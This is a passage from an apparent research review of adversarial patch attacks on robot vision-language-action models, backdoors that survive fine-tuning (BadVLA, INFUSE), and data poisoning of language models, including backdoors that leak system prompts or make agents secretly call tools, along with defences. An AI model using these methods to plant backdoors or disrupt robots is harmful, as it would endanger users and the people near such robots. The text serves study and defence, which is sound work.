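Attacks may also transfer between models through common ancestry. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes an attacker who has only the public vision-language model from which a company built its robot model. A patch designed on that ancestor can work on several of its descendants. It works best when fine-tuning has preserved the ancestor's visual features and the robot model reads its actions directly from them. It is weak against models similar to π0.5, which refine their actions over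 repeated steps and smooth out the disturbance. The attacker also has to know which ancestor the company used, and a company can keep that secret.

### One patch for forty tasks

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. Its patch was designed on FastWAM, a world action model, or robot model that learns to predict future video as well as actions. FastWAM was built from a video generator (Yuan, Dong et al., 2026, *Fast-WAM*), but it skips the video prediction in use. It passes the current camera images through the video network once, and a second network, the action expert, turns the result into the next 32 movements. In FastWAM, unlike in OpenVLA, the instruction influences the visual features, so a patch may alter them differently for different tasks.

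The patch was a simulated 25-centimetre square that lay flat on the surface under an object the robot had to handle. Liu and colleagues optimised it on only the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, then tested it on all forty tasks, with 100 trials per suite. They made two versions using different measures of disturbance. The table gives FastWAM's success rates, in percent, with the version that did more damage on average.

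| Suite | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (used to design the patch) | 93 | 42 | 11 |
| Object | 96 | 69 | 8 |
| Spatial | 98 | 55 | 49 |
| Goal | 95 | 83 | 62 |

The patch clearly disrupted tasks that it was not designed against, and it did even more damage on LIBERO-Object than on the suite used to design it. But the effect was very uneven, and any patterned square under the object would have caused much of it. On LIBERO-Spatial, a random patch lowered success by 43 points and the optimised one by 49. With 100 trials each, that difference could easily be chance. With the other version of the optimised patch, success on that suite was 58 percent, slightly higher than with the random patch.

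On LIBERO-Goal, the best of the four suites for testing spread, the optimised patch lowered success by 21 percentage points more than the random one did. FastWAM still completed 62 percent of those trials with the patch under the object.

All forty tasks probably ran on the same checkpoint. Liu and colleagues don't name the one they used, but Hugging Face's *FastWAM* documentation page reports success rates of 94 to 99 percent for a single released checkpoint on all four suites, within about three points of the no-patch rates in the table. If they used that checkpoint, the same weights were almost useless on some tasks and fairly reliable on others with the same patch in view, so differences in the weights can't explain the differences between suites.

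### The same patch on separately trained models

Liu and colleagues then tried the patch on four other models without changing it. The table gives average success over the four suites, in percent.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
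| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 |

LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, and the last two are VLAs. The *LAWAM LIBERO SFT Release* notes describe training one checkpoint on all four suites combined. The random patch did much less harm to these four models than to FastWAM, so the optimised pattern accounts for most of their losses.

The patch did the most damage on similar suites across the five models. With the patch, success rates were 7 to 19 percent on LIBERO-Long and 7 to 36 percent on LIBERO-Object, but 33 to 74 percent on LIBERO-Goal and 44 to 80 percent on LIBERO-Spatial. Some combinations of task and patch seem to be hard for all of these models, much as some inputs were hard for all of Eckhardt and Lee's programs. The models aren't fully independent, since they all learned LIBERO tasks from demonstrations in the same simulator.

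This could seriously weaken a backup system. Suppose a company runs FastWAM with π0 as a backup on the LIBERO-Object tasks, and the patch is under the object in 1 percent of trials. FastWAM's failure rate is 4 percent without the patch and 92 percent with it, and π0's is 1 percent without it and 80 percent with it. Overall, FastWAM fails in 4.9 percent of trials and π0 in 1.8 percent, so if their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.09 percent. But when the patch is present, both must fail in at least 72 percent of trials, because their failure rates add up to 172 percent and any excess over 100 must be overlap. Both therefore fail in at least 0.72 percent of all trials, about eight times the rate for independent failures.

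π0's poor result is surprising after Lu and colleagues' patch had lowered its success only from 92 to 86 percent. Liu and colleagues adapted Lu and colleagues' method to FastWAM, used their own patch size and placement, and got π0's success down to 49 percent. So much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the source model and from putting a large patch directly under the object, not from a better way of choosing the pattern. "This patch does not transfer to that model" is a risky conclusion from a test with one placement.

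### Placement selects what fails

Liu and colleagues tested how much placement matters by moving the optimised patch to three fixed places on the table. FastWAM's average success rate was between 73 and 86 percent with the patch in those places, compared with 32.5 percent when it was under the object. A random patch under the object lowered success more than the optimised patch did elsewhere on the table.

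They also used six LIBERO-Long tasks in which the robot has to move two objects, with the patch under the second one. Across the five models, only 7 of 300 trials succeeded. In 265 of the 293 failures, however, the robot handled the first object correctly and failed only on the second, so the patch had not made the models generally incompetent.

This makes the attack more precise, since an attacker can move a printed square to choose which object the robot mishandles. It also means the damage can be quite local, even in a model whose tasks all use the same weights. Liu and colleagues did not include a random patch in the two-object test, so it's unclear how many of those failures the optimised pattern caused.

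Earlier work on image classifiers had found a different way to attack selectively. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with one shared backbone and a separate output network, or head, for each task. Some tasks may be hidden. For example, a face-recognition system might secretly estimate visitors' ages. The attacker knows the backbone and the heads for the visible tasks, but has neither the head nor any labelled examples for the hidden task.

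Zhe and colleagues made small changes to the whole image instead of using a patch. They tried to strip the backbone's output of information that only the hidden task needed, while keeping what the visible tasks needed. On datasets of faces and clothes, their attack degraded the hidden task at least 20 percent more than existing attacks that work without knowledge of the target, with limited effect on the visible tasks.

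A shared backbone can thus make a task vulnerable to an attacker who has never seen it. But the attack could leave the visible tasks working only because the tasks relied on partly different features. An operator who checks the visible tasks might find nothing wrong while the hidden one fails, so one working task is weak evidence that the others work.

### Simulated and real robots

Simulators are good for measuring a patch's effect because researchers can repeat a trial thousands of times from the same starting position with no patch, a random patch and an optimised patch. In LIBERO, though, a trial counts as a failure if the robot doesn't finish in time, whether it stopped harmlessly or hit something. The models have also learned from demonstrations with a narrow range of objects and camera views, which may be why even a random square under an object disrupts some of them. The same square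 might not affect a robot that has worked in hundreds of kitchens.

The real-robot results are smaller and mixed. Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate above 43 percent over 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, but elsewhere describe this figure as the increase in the failure rate. The robot moved erratically during successful attacks. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each, and the robot failed every time with their patch in view. They suggest that transfer to real robots is usually harder because real scenes have more clutter and blur, and because the machinery smooths out some bad decisions. Liu and colleagues report that their printed patches also disrupted a real robot.

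*Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), has the most detailed comparison of simulated and real attacks. They placed a patterned ball with a radius of three centimetres at random in the robot's workspace. In the RoboTwin simulator, they tested π0 and another model, RDT, on 13 tasks for a two-armed robot, including opening a laptop and pressing a stapler.

On a clean table, the ball lowered average success by 40 percentage points for π0 and 32 for RDT. In both models, every task lost between 47 and 58 percent of its usual success. These losses are far more uniform than the patch results on LIBERO. The attack also worked with clutter and changing light, where the models succeeded about 35 percent of the time without the ball and 2 percent with it.

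Yang and colleagues optimised the ball across both models and the set of tasks. Their experiment therefore shows that one object can harm many tasks at once, but it doesn't show that the harm spreads to tasks the ball wasn't optimised for. They also don't report a test with a plain or randomly patterned ball, so some of the damage may have come from having an unexpected ball in the way.

They then made a physical ball and tested it on a real robot in five of the tasks. Average success fell from 60 to 28 percent for π0 and from 43 to 18 percent for RDT. These drops were about four fifths as large as those in the simulator, so the gap between the simulator and the real robot was much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found with patches.

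### Defences

Researchers have put far less work into stopping these attacks than into improving them. Wang and colleagues tested their patches against four existing defences, including JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from the picture. The patches still worked against most of them.

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* recommends organising defences by ancestor, the public vision-language model from which a robot model descends. Testers could keep a collection of patches for each ancestor, try them on every robot model descended from it, and use them as training examples. Monitoring requests to the robot model would not reveal the attacker, because the attacker never needs to send any. The defender has to find the patch in the camera image or notice that the robot is behaving oddly.

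Wang and colleagues suggest estimating where the arm's joints must be from its physical structure, and rejecting anything in the image that contradicts the estimate. This check could help if Fu and colleagues are right that models mistake patches for arms, but it would probably have to be separate from the robot model. FastWAM already received readings of the robot's own position along with the camera images, and still failed most trials with the optimised patch under the object.

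## Experiments with backdoors carried into new tasks

A backdoor, unlike a patch, is in the weights, so every copy of the model has it. If it survives when other developers fine-tune their copies on clean data, one attack on the original model could affect many companies whose robots do different jobs. If the fine-tuning removes it, those companies are fairly well isolated from one another.

Researchers studied backdoors that carry into new tasks in other networks before they studied them in robots. In 2021, *BadEncoder* described backdoors in pretrained image encoders, and *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* described them in pretrained language models. Models that other people built on either kind of pretrained model for their own tasks could inherit the backdoor.

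An attacker may need to alter only one part of the network. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, tested a vision-language model with a backdoor only in its image encoder. The trigger still produced the attacker's chosen output 97 percent of the time.

### A backdoor in the perception module

*BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of attack to VLAs. The attacker first alters the perception module, which turns the camera picture into features, so that a trigger in the picture changes the features drastically. Pictures without the trigger still give almost the same features as before. The attacker then freezes the module, so that further training can't change it, and trains the rest of the model on clean data.

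The backdoor works across tasks because it is in the perception module, so no task-specific part of the model has to learn it. The later parts learn to act on normal features. When the trigger appears, they receive features unlike any in their training, and the robot fails whatever its instruction. A new task trained on top of the same perception module would probably have the backdoor too.

Zhou, Tie and colleagues measured the change in the features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Before the attack, the features of a picture with and without the trigger had a similarity of 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees. After the attack, the similarity was 0.21, an angle of about 78 degrees.

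They tested the attack on four OpenVLA models, one for each LIBERO suite. With a block of pixels as the trigger, the models succeeded in 95 to 97 percent of trials when the block was absent and in none when it was present. Models without the backdoor succeeded at least 95 percent of the time with the block in view, so the block alone did not cause the failures. A red mug and a red stick worked almost as well as triggers. The robot typically started normally and drifted off course over many steps, so an observer might not notice anything wrong at first.

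Li and colleagues repeated the attack on the VLAs OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast. With the trigger present, each model's average failure rate was between 98 and 100 percent, so the attack doesn't depend on one architecture.

Making a robot do something specific is harder than making it fail. Li and colleagues' own backdoor, triggered by a popcorn container and the word "magic", is meant to make the robot carry out a sequence of actions that the attacker chose. On OpenVLA, it worked in at least 90 percent of trials on three of the LIBERO suites but only 19 percent on LIBERO-Long, although they had poisoned some demonstrations of every task. The average over all three architectures was 58 percent. A backdoor that only has to cause failure will probably carry over to new tasks more easily than one that has to produce a particular movement.

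### Moving the backdoor to another suite

Zhou, Tie and colleagues then tested the backdoored model for each suite on the other three, both without further training and after fine-tuning it on clean demonstrations from the new suite.

Without further training, the attack success rate was 0 percent in all 12 combinations. This looks like immunity, but the models also had 0 percent success on the new suites with no trigger present. They had never learned those tasks, so the trigger had nothing to disrupt. The attack scored zero because of how *BadVLA* defines attack success:

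attack success = (1 − S_t / B_t) × (S_c / B_c), up to a maximum of 100 percent.

S is the backdoored model's task success rate and B is that of an ordinary model. The subscript t marks trials with the trigger, and c marks trials without it. The ratio S_c / B_c lowers the score of an attack that damages performance without the trigger, since users would notice the damage. If S_c is zero, the score is zero whatever the trigger does, whereas a model that fails every trial scores 100 percent under Li and colleagues' definition.

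After fine-tuning on the new suite, the results were very different. Each table cell gives the success rate without the trigger, followed by the attack success rate, both in percent.

| Suite of the backdoored model | Moved to Spatial | Moved to Object | Moved to Goal | Moved to Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | – | 100 / 100 | 95.0 / 96.6 | 78.3 / 82.4 |
| Object | 95.0 / 100 | – | 93.3 / 94.9 | 93.3 / 98.2 |
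| Goal | 100 / 100 | 96.7 / 98.4 | – | 81.7 / 86.0 |
| Long | 86.7 / 91.3 | 98.3 / 100 | 70.0 / 71.2 | – |

The lowest attack score is 71.2 percent, for the model that moved from LIBERO-Long to LIBERO-Goal, but the robot never succeeded with the trigger in view. The score is low only because the model had become worse at its tasks without the trigger. Its success rate there was 70.0 percent, compared with 98.3 percent for an ordinary model. Since 70.0 / 98.3 is already 71.2 percent, the other factor in the score, 1 − S_t / B_t, must equal 1.

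The same calculation works for nine of the other cells. For example, moving from Spatial to Long gives 78.3 / 95.0, or 82.4 percent, which matches the published score. In the remaining two, Goal to Spatial and Spatial to Object, the backdoored model did slightly better than the ordinary one and the score reached its maximum, so success with the trigger could have been as high as 5 percent in the first and 2 percent in the second. The published percentages are consistent with 60 trials per cell. A true success rate of a few percent is therefore possible in any single cell, but hardly possible as an average over the ten cells with no successes.

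Fine-tuning on clean data thus restored the models' usefulness but, judging by these numbers, left the backdoor intact. The flaw passed from one parent model to separate descendants that had learned different tasks. Zhou, Tie and colleagues fine-tuned a new model for each combination, so the experiment doesn't show one checkpoint failing at all forty tasks.

They also don't specify whether the perception module stayed frozen while the models learned the new suite. If it did, the backdoor could hardly have disappeared, and the result would be weak evidence that a backdoor survives when a user fine-tunes the whole model.

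### Survival through ordinary fine-tuning

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, studied an attacker who controls the base model but has no influence on what users do with it. BadVLA did much worse in this setting, with an average attack success of 31.7 percent by the same formula after clean fine-tuning on the LIBERO suites. The robots still completed their tasks in 54 to 68 percent of trials with the trigger in view. Zhou, Wei and colleagues argue that BadVLA works well only if the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the lower score, but the high scores in the table above probably don't apply to a user who fine-tunes everything.

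The researchers' own attack, INFUSE, survives fine-tuning. They first measured how much fine-tuning changes each part of a vision-language-action model. In OpenVLA-OFT, the average weight in the vision encoder, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the average weight in the action head, the part that outputs movements. INFUSE puts the backdoor in the parts that change little. When they put it in the parts that change most, attack success after fine-tuning was 10.8 percent, and when they spread it over the whole model, it was 42.2 percent.

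These measurements are also relevant to isolation between users. Two companies that fine-tune the same base model get separate checkpoints, but nearly all the difference between them may be in the last few layers. The parts that process images and language stay nearly identical, so for those parts, sharing a base model is not very different from sharing a checkpoint.

Kim and colleagues' results with a frozen vision encoder suggest that small changes can still matter, but such changes don't necessarily remove a backdoor. Clean demonstrations never contain the trigger, so training on them never penalises the model for how it responds to the trigger, and the backdoor can fade only as a side effect of learning something else.

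To test INFUSE on new tasks, Zhou, Wei and colleagues planted the backdoor during training on LIBERO-90, the ninety tasks in the larger LIBERO suite that are not among the ten in LIBERO-Long. They then fine-tuned copies on clean data for each of the four usual suites. They also tried the attack on SpatialVLA in SimplerEnv, another simulator, and on a real robot arm. A typical trigger was a blue mug. The table gives average percentages after clean fine-tuning.

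| Setting | INFUSE: success without trigger | INFUSE: success with trigger | INFUSE: attack success | BadVLA: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 95.0 | 3.1 | 95.3 | 31.7 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 90.7 | 8.2 | 85.9 | 45.2 |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 40.8 | 0.7 | 91.7 | 39.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real arm | 28.3 | 5.3 | 79.8 | 36.6 |

The LIBERO results are the most convincing, because the robots performed their tasks well when the mug was absent. On the real arm, even a model with no backdoor succeeded in only 29.3 percent of trials. The 79.8 percent figure therefore means that the trigger eliminated most of a small number of successes. Success without the trigger was also low in SimplerEnv, at below 30 percent on three of the four tasks.

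Another group has since reproduced the main result. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted INFUSE in OpenVLA, fine-tuned the model on clean data and ran 500 trials per suite in each condition. The robot succeeded in 93 to 98 percent of trials without the trigger and failed all 2,000 trials with it.

A backdoor like this can make ordinary reliability tests misleading. Suppose one company fine-tunes the poisoned OpenVLA for the LIBERO-Object tasks, another fine-tunes it for the LIBERO-Goal tasks, and their robots work side by side. In Zhou, Wei and colleagues' clean tests, the Object model failed 2 percent of trials and the Goal model failed 6 percent. If these failures were independent, both robots would fail together in 0.12 percent of trials. With the mug in view, the Object model failed every trial and the Goal model failed 95 percent, so if both robots saw the mug, they would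 fail together in 95 percent of trials. Neither company could have discovered this from any number of clean tests.

### Evidence from other kinds of model

Studies of language models also find that backdoors can survive a change of task, though often weakened. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it. The model acquired the backdoor while being trained to program. After it was fine-tuned to classify news articles, the attack's success rate fell to about 40 percent. The model classified news with 91.55 percent accuracy, compared with 91.68 percent for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

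*Kerkoporta* (2026) reports that a backdoor in coding agents survived reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The attack success rate went from 94.8 to 96.2 percent in a model with four billion parameters, and from 84.1 to 83.8 percent in one with nine billion. The training also restored most or all of the ordinary performance the models had lost in acquiring the backdoor. But it lasted only 12 steps for the smaller model and 22 for the larger, so the backdoor might not survive a longer run.

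The same agents also worked in tool set-ups they hadn't encountered when they learned the backdoor. The trigger still had an effect there, but a weaker one when the tools differed more from the original ones. Every set-up used the same weights, so sharing a checkpoint didn't make every use of the model equally vulnerable.

A user who doesn't trust a model's weights could use distillation, which trains a new network from scratch to imitate the model's outputs. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) tested this with image classifiers. Backdoors with artificial triggers worked almost perfectly in the original models and almost never in the new ones, as long as the distillation used clean images. But one kind of backdoor, which relies on features that occur naturally in images, did transfer, because the original model also used those features for its ordinary task and the new model learned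 them from it. Training new weights therefore gives much better isolation from most of these attacks than fine-tuning does, but a model that learns from a compromised teacher isn't fully independent of it.

### Blocking the trigger

The simplest defences alter every camera image before the model receives it, to try to disrupt the trigger. Fu, Guo and colleagues tested JPEG compression and random noise against BadVLA and INFUSE. With either defence, the model still failed every trial in which the trigger was present.

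Their own defence, TrustVLA, works much better. It runs alongside the robot model without changing its weights. The user first records some clean runs in the robot's own surroundings, and TrustVLA learns from them how the model's internal uncertainty normally varies across the picture and from layer to layer. When a trigger is in view, the uncertainty becomes unusually uniform across the picture in the late layers. TrustVLA combines this and related signs into a score, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

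TrustVLA then looks for the cause of the alarm. It masks small regions of the picture one at a time, choosing those that receive unusual attention in the late layers, and checks whether the score returns to normal. If it does, TrustVLA fills in that region to match its surroundings and passes the repaired picture to the model. If no small region accounts for the alarm, TrustVLA is supposed to stop the robot.

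Fu, Guo and colleagues define attack success as the share of a model's normal successes that the trigger eliminates. TrustVLA reduced attack success from 100 percent to an average of 7.0 percent for BadVLA and 2.2 percent for INFUSE. It detected the trigger in 3,989 of 4,000 trials that had one and raised no false alarms in 4,000 trials without one. Most of the remaining failures came from imperfect repairs, not missed triggers. When the researchers gave the system the exact location of the BadVLA trigger, average task success rose from 90 to 96 percent.

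It also helped on a real robot running a version of π0.5 with the BadVLA backdoor. Each task had 30 trials per condition:

| Condition | Put strawberries in a bowl | Stack blocks on a plate |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the backdoor | 26 | 30 |
| Backdoor, no trigger | 17 | 28 |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor, trigger present, TrustVLA on | 15 | 24 |

The backdoor wasn't well hidden on the strawberry task, where it lowered the number of successful trials from 26 to 17 even without a trigger. A company that compared the model with a clean one might have noticed the drop.

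The monitoring added little delay on clean runs, between 6 and 21 milliseconds for a model call that otherwise takes about 105 milliseconds. With a trigger present, the average delay rose to between 16 and 50 milliseconds. The user needs access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. The user also needs enough clean examples to set the threshold. In a separate test on stored examples, the false-alarm rate was 17 percent with five clean examples and 2.5 percent with forty.

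TrustVLA is built for triggers that occupy a small part of the picture, at most about 6 percent in these experiments. It can't repair a picture if the trigger is a tint over the whole image or an object the robot has to handle, and it doesn't address trigger phrases in the instruction. Fu, Guo and colleagues also trained a backdoor to evade it. TrustVLA still caught all 100 trials with the trigger, but a more determined attacker might do better.

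### Repairing the weights

Repairing a model would be better than monitoring it if the repair worked, because it would add no overhead while the robot was running. Fine-Pruning, an older method that removes suspicious units from the network and then retrains it, badly damaged OpenVLA's performance. After Fu, Guo and colleagues applied it to the INFUSE model for LIBERO-Spatial, the robot failed all 500 clean trials.

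Another method compares the model with a clean base checkpoint and resets the modules that differ most. Zhou, Wei and colleagues found that resetting a fifth of the modules left INFUSE's attack success at 90.4 percent. When Fu, Guo and colleagues reset the same proportion, attack success fell to 21 percent on LIBERO-Spatial but stayed at 99 percent on LIBERO-Goal.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues have a more precise repair, OrthoPurify, which they tested on models that caption pictures and answer questions about them. It relies on the direction in which training moved the weights. Let W_pre be the trusted weights from before the suspicious fine-tuning, W the weights afterwards, and Δ = W − W_pre the change. The defender fine-tunes a copy of W_pre for a few steps on clean examples and finds the main directions in which its weights move. Most of the main directions in Δ lie within 30 degrees of these,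 but one or a few are more than 70 degrees away. Those turn out to be essential to the backdoor. If the columns of a matrix D are the suspicious directions, each of length 1, the repaired weights are

W_repaired = W − Δ D Dᵀ.

The subtracted term is the part of the change that lies along the suspicious directions. For example, if fine-tuning changed two weights by 3 and 2, and only the second weight's direction is suspicious, the repair keeps the 3 and cancels the 2.

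In the main experiments, the repair cut attack success to 0 percent in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six kinds of backdoor. Ordinary performance mostly held up. The largest drop was in question answering, where the score fell from 70 to 61. When the backdoor was in the image encoder alone, the repair cut attack success from 97 to 7 percent. It used 64 clean examples, though eight were enough in one set of tests.

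Ordinary clean fine-tuning was far less dependable in the same experiments. On one captioning model, it left attack success above 83 percent for five of the six backdoors. On another model, it nearly eliminated one backdoor but reduced the question-answering score from 84 to 9. Fine-tuning a model until the backdoor disappears may therefore destroy most of the model's usefulness.

OrthoPurify's main limitation is that the defender needs trusted weights from before the attack. A company that outsourced its fine-tuning can get them by downloading the original model again, but one that downloaded a base model already backdoored with INFUSE may have no clean version to compare with. Robot models also differ enough from captioning models that the method would need to be tested on them separately.

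Shared weights may sometimes help the defender. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports experiments on an eight-billion-parameter language model with several backdoors, some of which made it switch languages. Training the model to ignore the trigger for one language-switching backdoor also removed another, even though the model had acquired both during pretraining. A defender might therefore be able to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger, if the backdoor is similar enough to a known one.

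## Experiments that poison some tasks and test others

In most of the robot experiments so far, backdoors reached many tasks because the attacker had poisoned data for every task or, as in BadVLA, altered a part of the network that every task uses. Many real attackers could do less. Someone who contributes to a public dataset, for example, might be able to add bad examples to only a handful of tasks out of hundreds. If those examples also damage tasks with clean data, checking a task's own data isn't enough to make that task safe.

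*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to test this on large language models. Zhao and colleagues had poisoned conventional multi-task models in 2018, and Sun, Cong and colleagues had poisoned federated learning, in which many devices train one model together, in 2021. Instruction-tuned language models, which are fine-tuned on many tasks written as instructions, allow a stricter test because they can attempt tasks that were not in their training data.

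### A trigger phrase in a few tasks

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned T5 language models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on a public collection of tasks that anyone can contribute to. Their trigger was a phrase, usually "James Bond", in the text the model had to process.

Their first experiment used tasks with a positive or negative answer, such as whether a review is favourable or a comment is toxic. They trained a model on ten of these tasks and put poisoned examples in five of them, to teach it that any text mentioning James Bond is positive. Then they tested it on 13 other tasks, using negative texts that contained the name. With only 100 poisoned examples, a model with three billion parameters labelled 92.8 percent of these texts as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. Even when every poisoned example had a correct label, 100 of them produced an error rate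 of 55.6 percent.

The choice of poisoned examples affected which tasks they damaged. Examples picked at random caused errors on 84 percent of texts in the new sentiment tasks but only 38 percent in the new toxicity tasks. More carefully selected examples caused errors on 69 percent of the sentiment texts and 71 percent of the toxicity texts.

All these tasks involve nearly the same question, so some spread is unsurprising. The second experiment was a much harder test, with 756 training tasks and 119 held-out tasks from categories, such as writing titles, that were absent from training. The poisoned examples trained the model to give a useless answer whenever the phrase appeared. Wan and colleagues kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied how many tasks they came from. The table shows how many points, out of 100, the model lost on held-out tasks when the phrase was present,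 with ranges across training runs.

| Training tasks with poisoned examples | Points lost on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 8.1 |
| 2 | 10.6 |
| 18 | 8.0 to 43.5 |
| 36 | 42.9 to 46.0 |

The unpoisoned model also lost points, partly because inserting a new name into a text can make the expected answer wrong. Beyond that loss, poisoning two tasks added only 2.5 points of damage, while poisoning 36 tasks, fewer than 5 percent of the total, added 35 to 38. With 18 poisoned tasks, the damage did not spread to other tasks in one run but spread almost as much as with 36 in another, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.

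This is probably because the model learns whatever pattern best fits the poisoned examples. With 378 examples from each of two tasks, it can learn to give a useless answer when the phrase appears in those two tasks. With 21 from each of 36 tasks, it is simpler to learn to do so wherever the phrase appears. Examples from many tasks have little in common except the phrase and the bad answer, so their gradient updates probably reinforce one another mainly where they connect those two things. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) similarly reports that sets of poisoned examples on similar topics kept pushing the weights in the same direction, and that the backdoor generalised less well than with a varied set.

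On held-out tasks, the attack mostly caused the model's output to break down. In the more successful version, the poisoned examples taught the model to answer with a particular phrase, but on held-out tasks it often produced a single character or nothing at all. Its answers averaged two characters, compared with 28 for the correct ones. On question-rewriting tasks, the score fell by almost 70 points.

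### Model size, filtering and early stopping

Wan and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size. On the positive-or-negative tasks, the model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter model. When they poisoned arbitrary tasks, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, lost 25.0. A larger model may learn a simple association from fewer examples, but it may also be better at limiting an odd behaviour to the tasks where it learned it.

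The researchers tried two defences on the positive-or-negative tasks. The first was to remove the training examples with the highest loss, since a wrong label tends to produce a high loss. Removing the top 6.3 percent of the data eliminated half of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the error rate on triggered texts fell from 92.8 to 35.2 percent, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3 percent.

This filter works only if the defender measures the loss at the right time. Wan and colleagues measured it after two passes through the data. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have required discarding 53.2 percent of the training set.

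The second defence was to train less, because the model learned the ordinary tasks faster than the poison. Stopping after two passes instead of ten reduced the error rate on triggered texts to 21.4 percent and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 percent. Using a tenth of the learning rate gave an error rate of 29.9 percent and lowered ordinary accuracy by 8 percent. A developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned has to accept this loss of accuracy even if the data is clean.

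Checking examples individually has another weakness. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to create a backdoor by itself, yet create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone don't show whether the bad behaviour goes with the trigger or with the task in general, and the clean examples show that it goes with the trigger. A defender who tests a suspicious batch separately may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

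### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

A generalist trains on hundreds of tasks and much more data than a specialist. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that extra clean data mostly doesn't dilute a few bad examples. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made the models produce gibberish. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 the attack worked about equally well at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training data.

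The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues taught an eight-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. However, further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

These experiments did not test whether a backdoor spreads from one task to another. They are relevant because a generalist usually needs data from many contributors. If the number of poisoned examples an attack requires stays the same as the number of contributors grows, the attack becomes easier.

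More complicated behaviour seems to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors that make an AI agent secretly use a tool, in 161 training runs of a four-billion-parameter model. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the model never learned a backdoor from fewer than 750, even when they made up nearly half of the training set.

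*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also planted backdoors for agents, but in pretraining data. In a four-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts after later training at the two lowest poisoning rates. The lower rate, 0.0005 percent, comes to about 500,000 tokens if it is a share of tokens, compared with about 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. An amount of poison that reliably produces gibberish may therefore be far too small to produce a skilled action that survives later training. But there was only one run at each rate, and Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through similar later training.

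### Poison that stays in one task

An attacker may prefer to corrupt only one task, because the misbehavior is then harder to catch. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on 12 language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and ten poisoned examples from one other task, usually writing a poem from a title. The poisoned poems all mentioned something the attacker wanted to insert, such as a certain country or year. The task itself served as the trigger, so there was no trigger phrase.

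On average, 38.8 percent of the models' new poems contained the attacker's content, and in the most successful configuration 91.5 percent did. On 50 other tasks, the same content appeared in 0.47 percent of answers on average and in at most 6.6 percent for any model and configuration. The original models never produced it on those tasks, so the poison caused this small amount of leakage.

The models learned a general rule about years but applied it almost only to poems. In one version, the poisoned poems mentioned seven different years, roughly from the second half of the twentieth century, and the models went on to use 39 on average. About 82 percent of the years they inserted had not appeared in any poisoned example.

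This fits with Wan and colleagues' finding that when poisoned examples from 36 tasks shared a phrase, the phrase also caused failures in new tasks. The poisoned examples in *PoisonForge* instead shared a task, and a thousand clean examples showed the model how to behave in other tasks. The test of leakage was somewhat lenient, though. A task that calls for a one-word answer leaves little room to mention Guatemala, and an average over 50 tasks could hide more leakage in the few that resemble writing a poem. Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour much more broadly, as in emergent misalignment.

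Model size again had no consistent effect, but the training method seemed to matter more. The average attack success rate was 4.7 percent when all the weights were retrained and 43.1 percent when small additions to the layers were trained instead. Sun, Suri and colleagues suggest that the additions concentrate the poison's influence in fewer directions. But they also used a learning rate ten times as high for the additions, and Wan and colleagues had found that lowering the learning rate alone could greatly weaken an attack.

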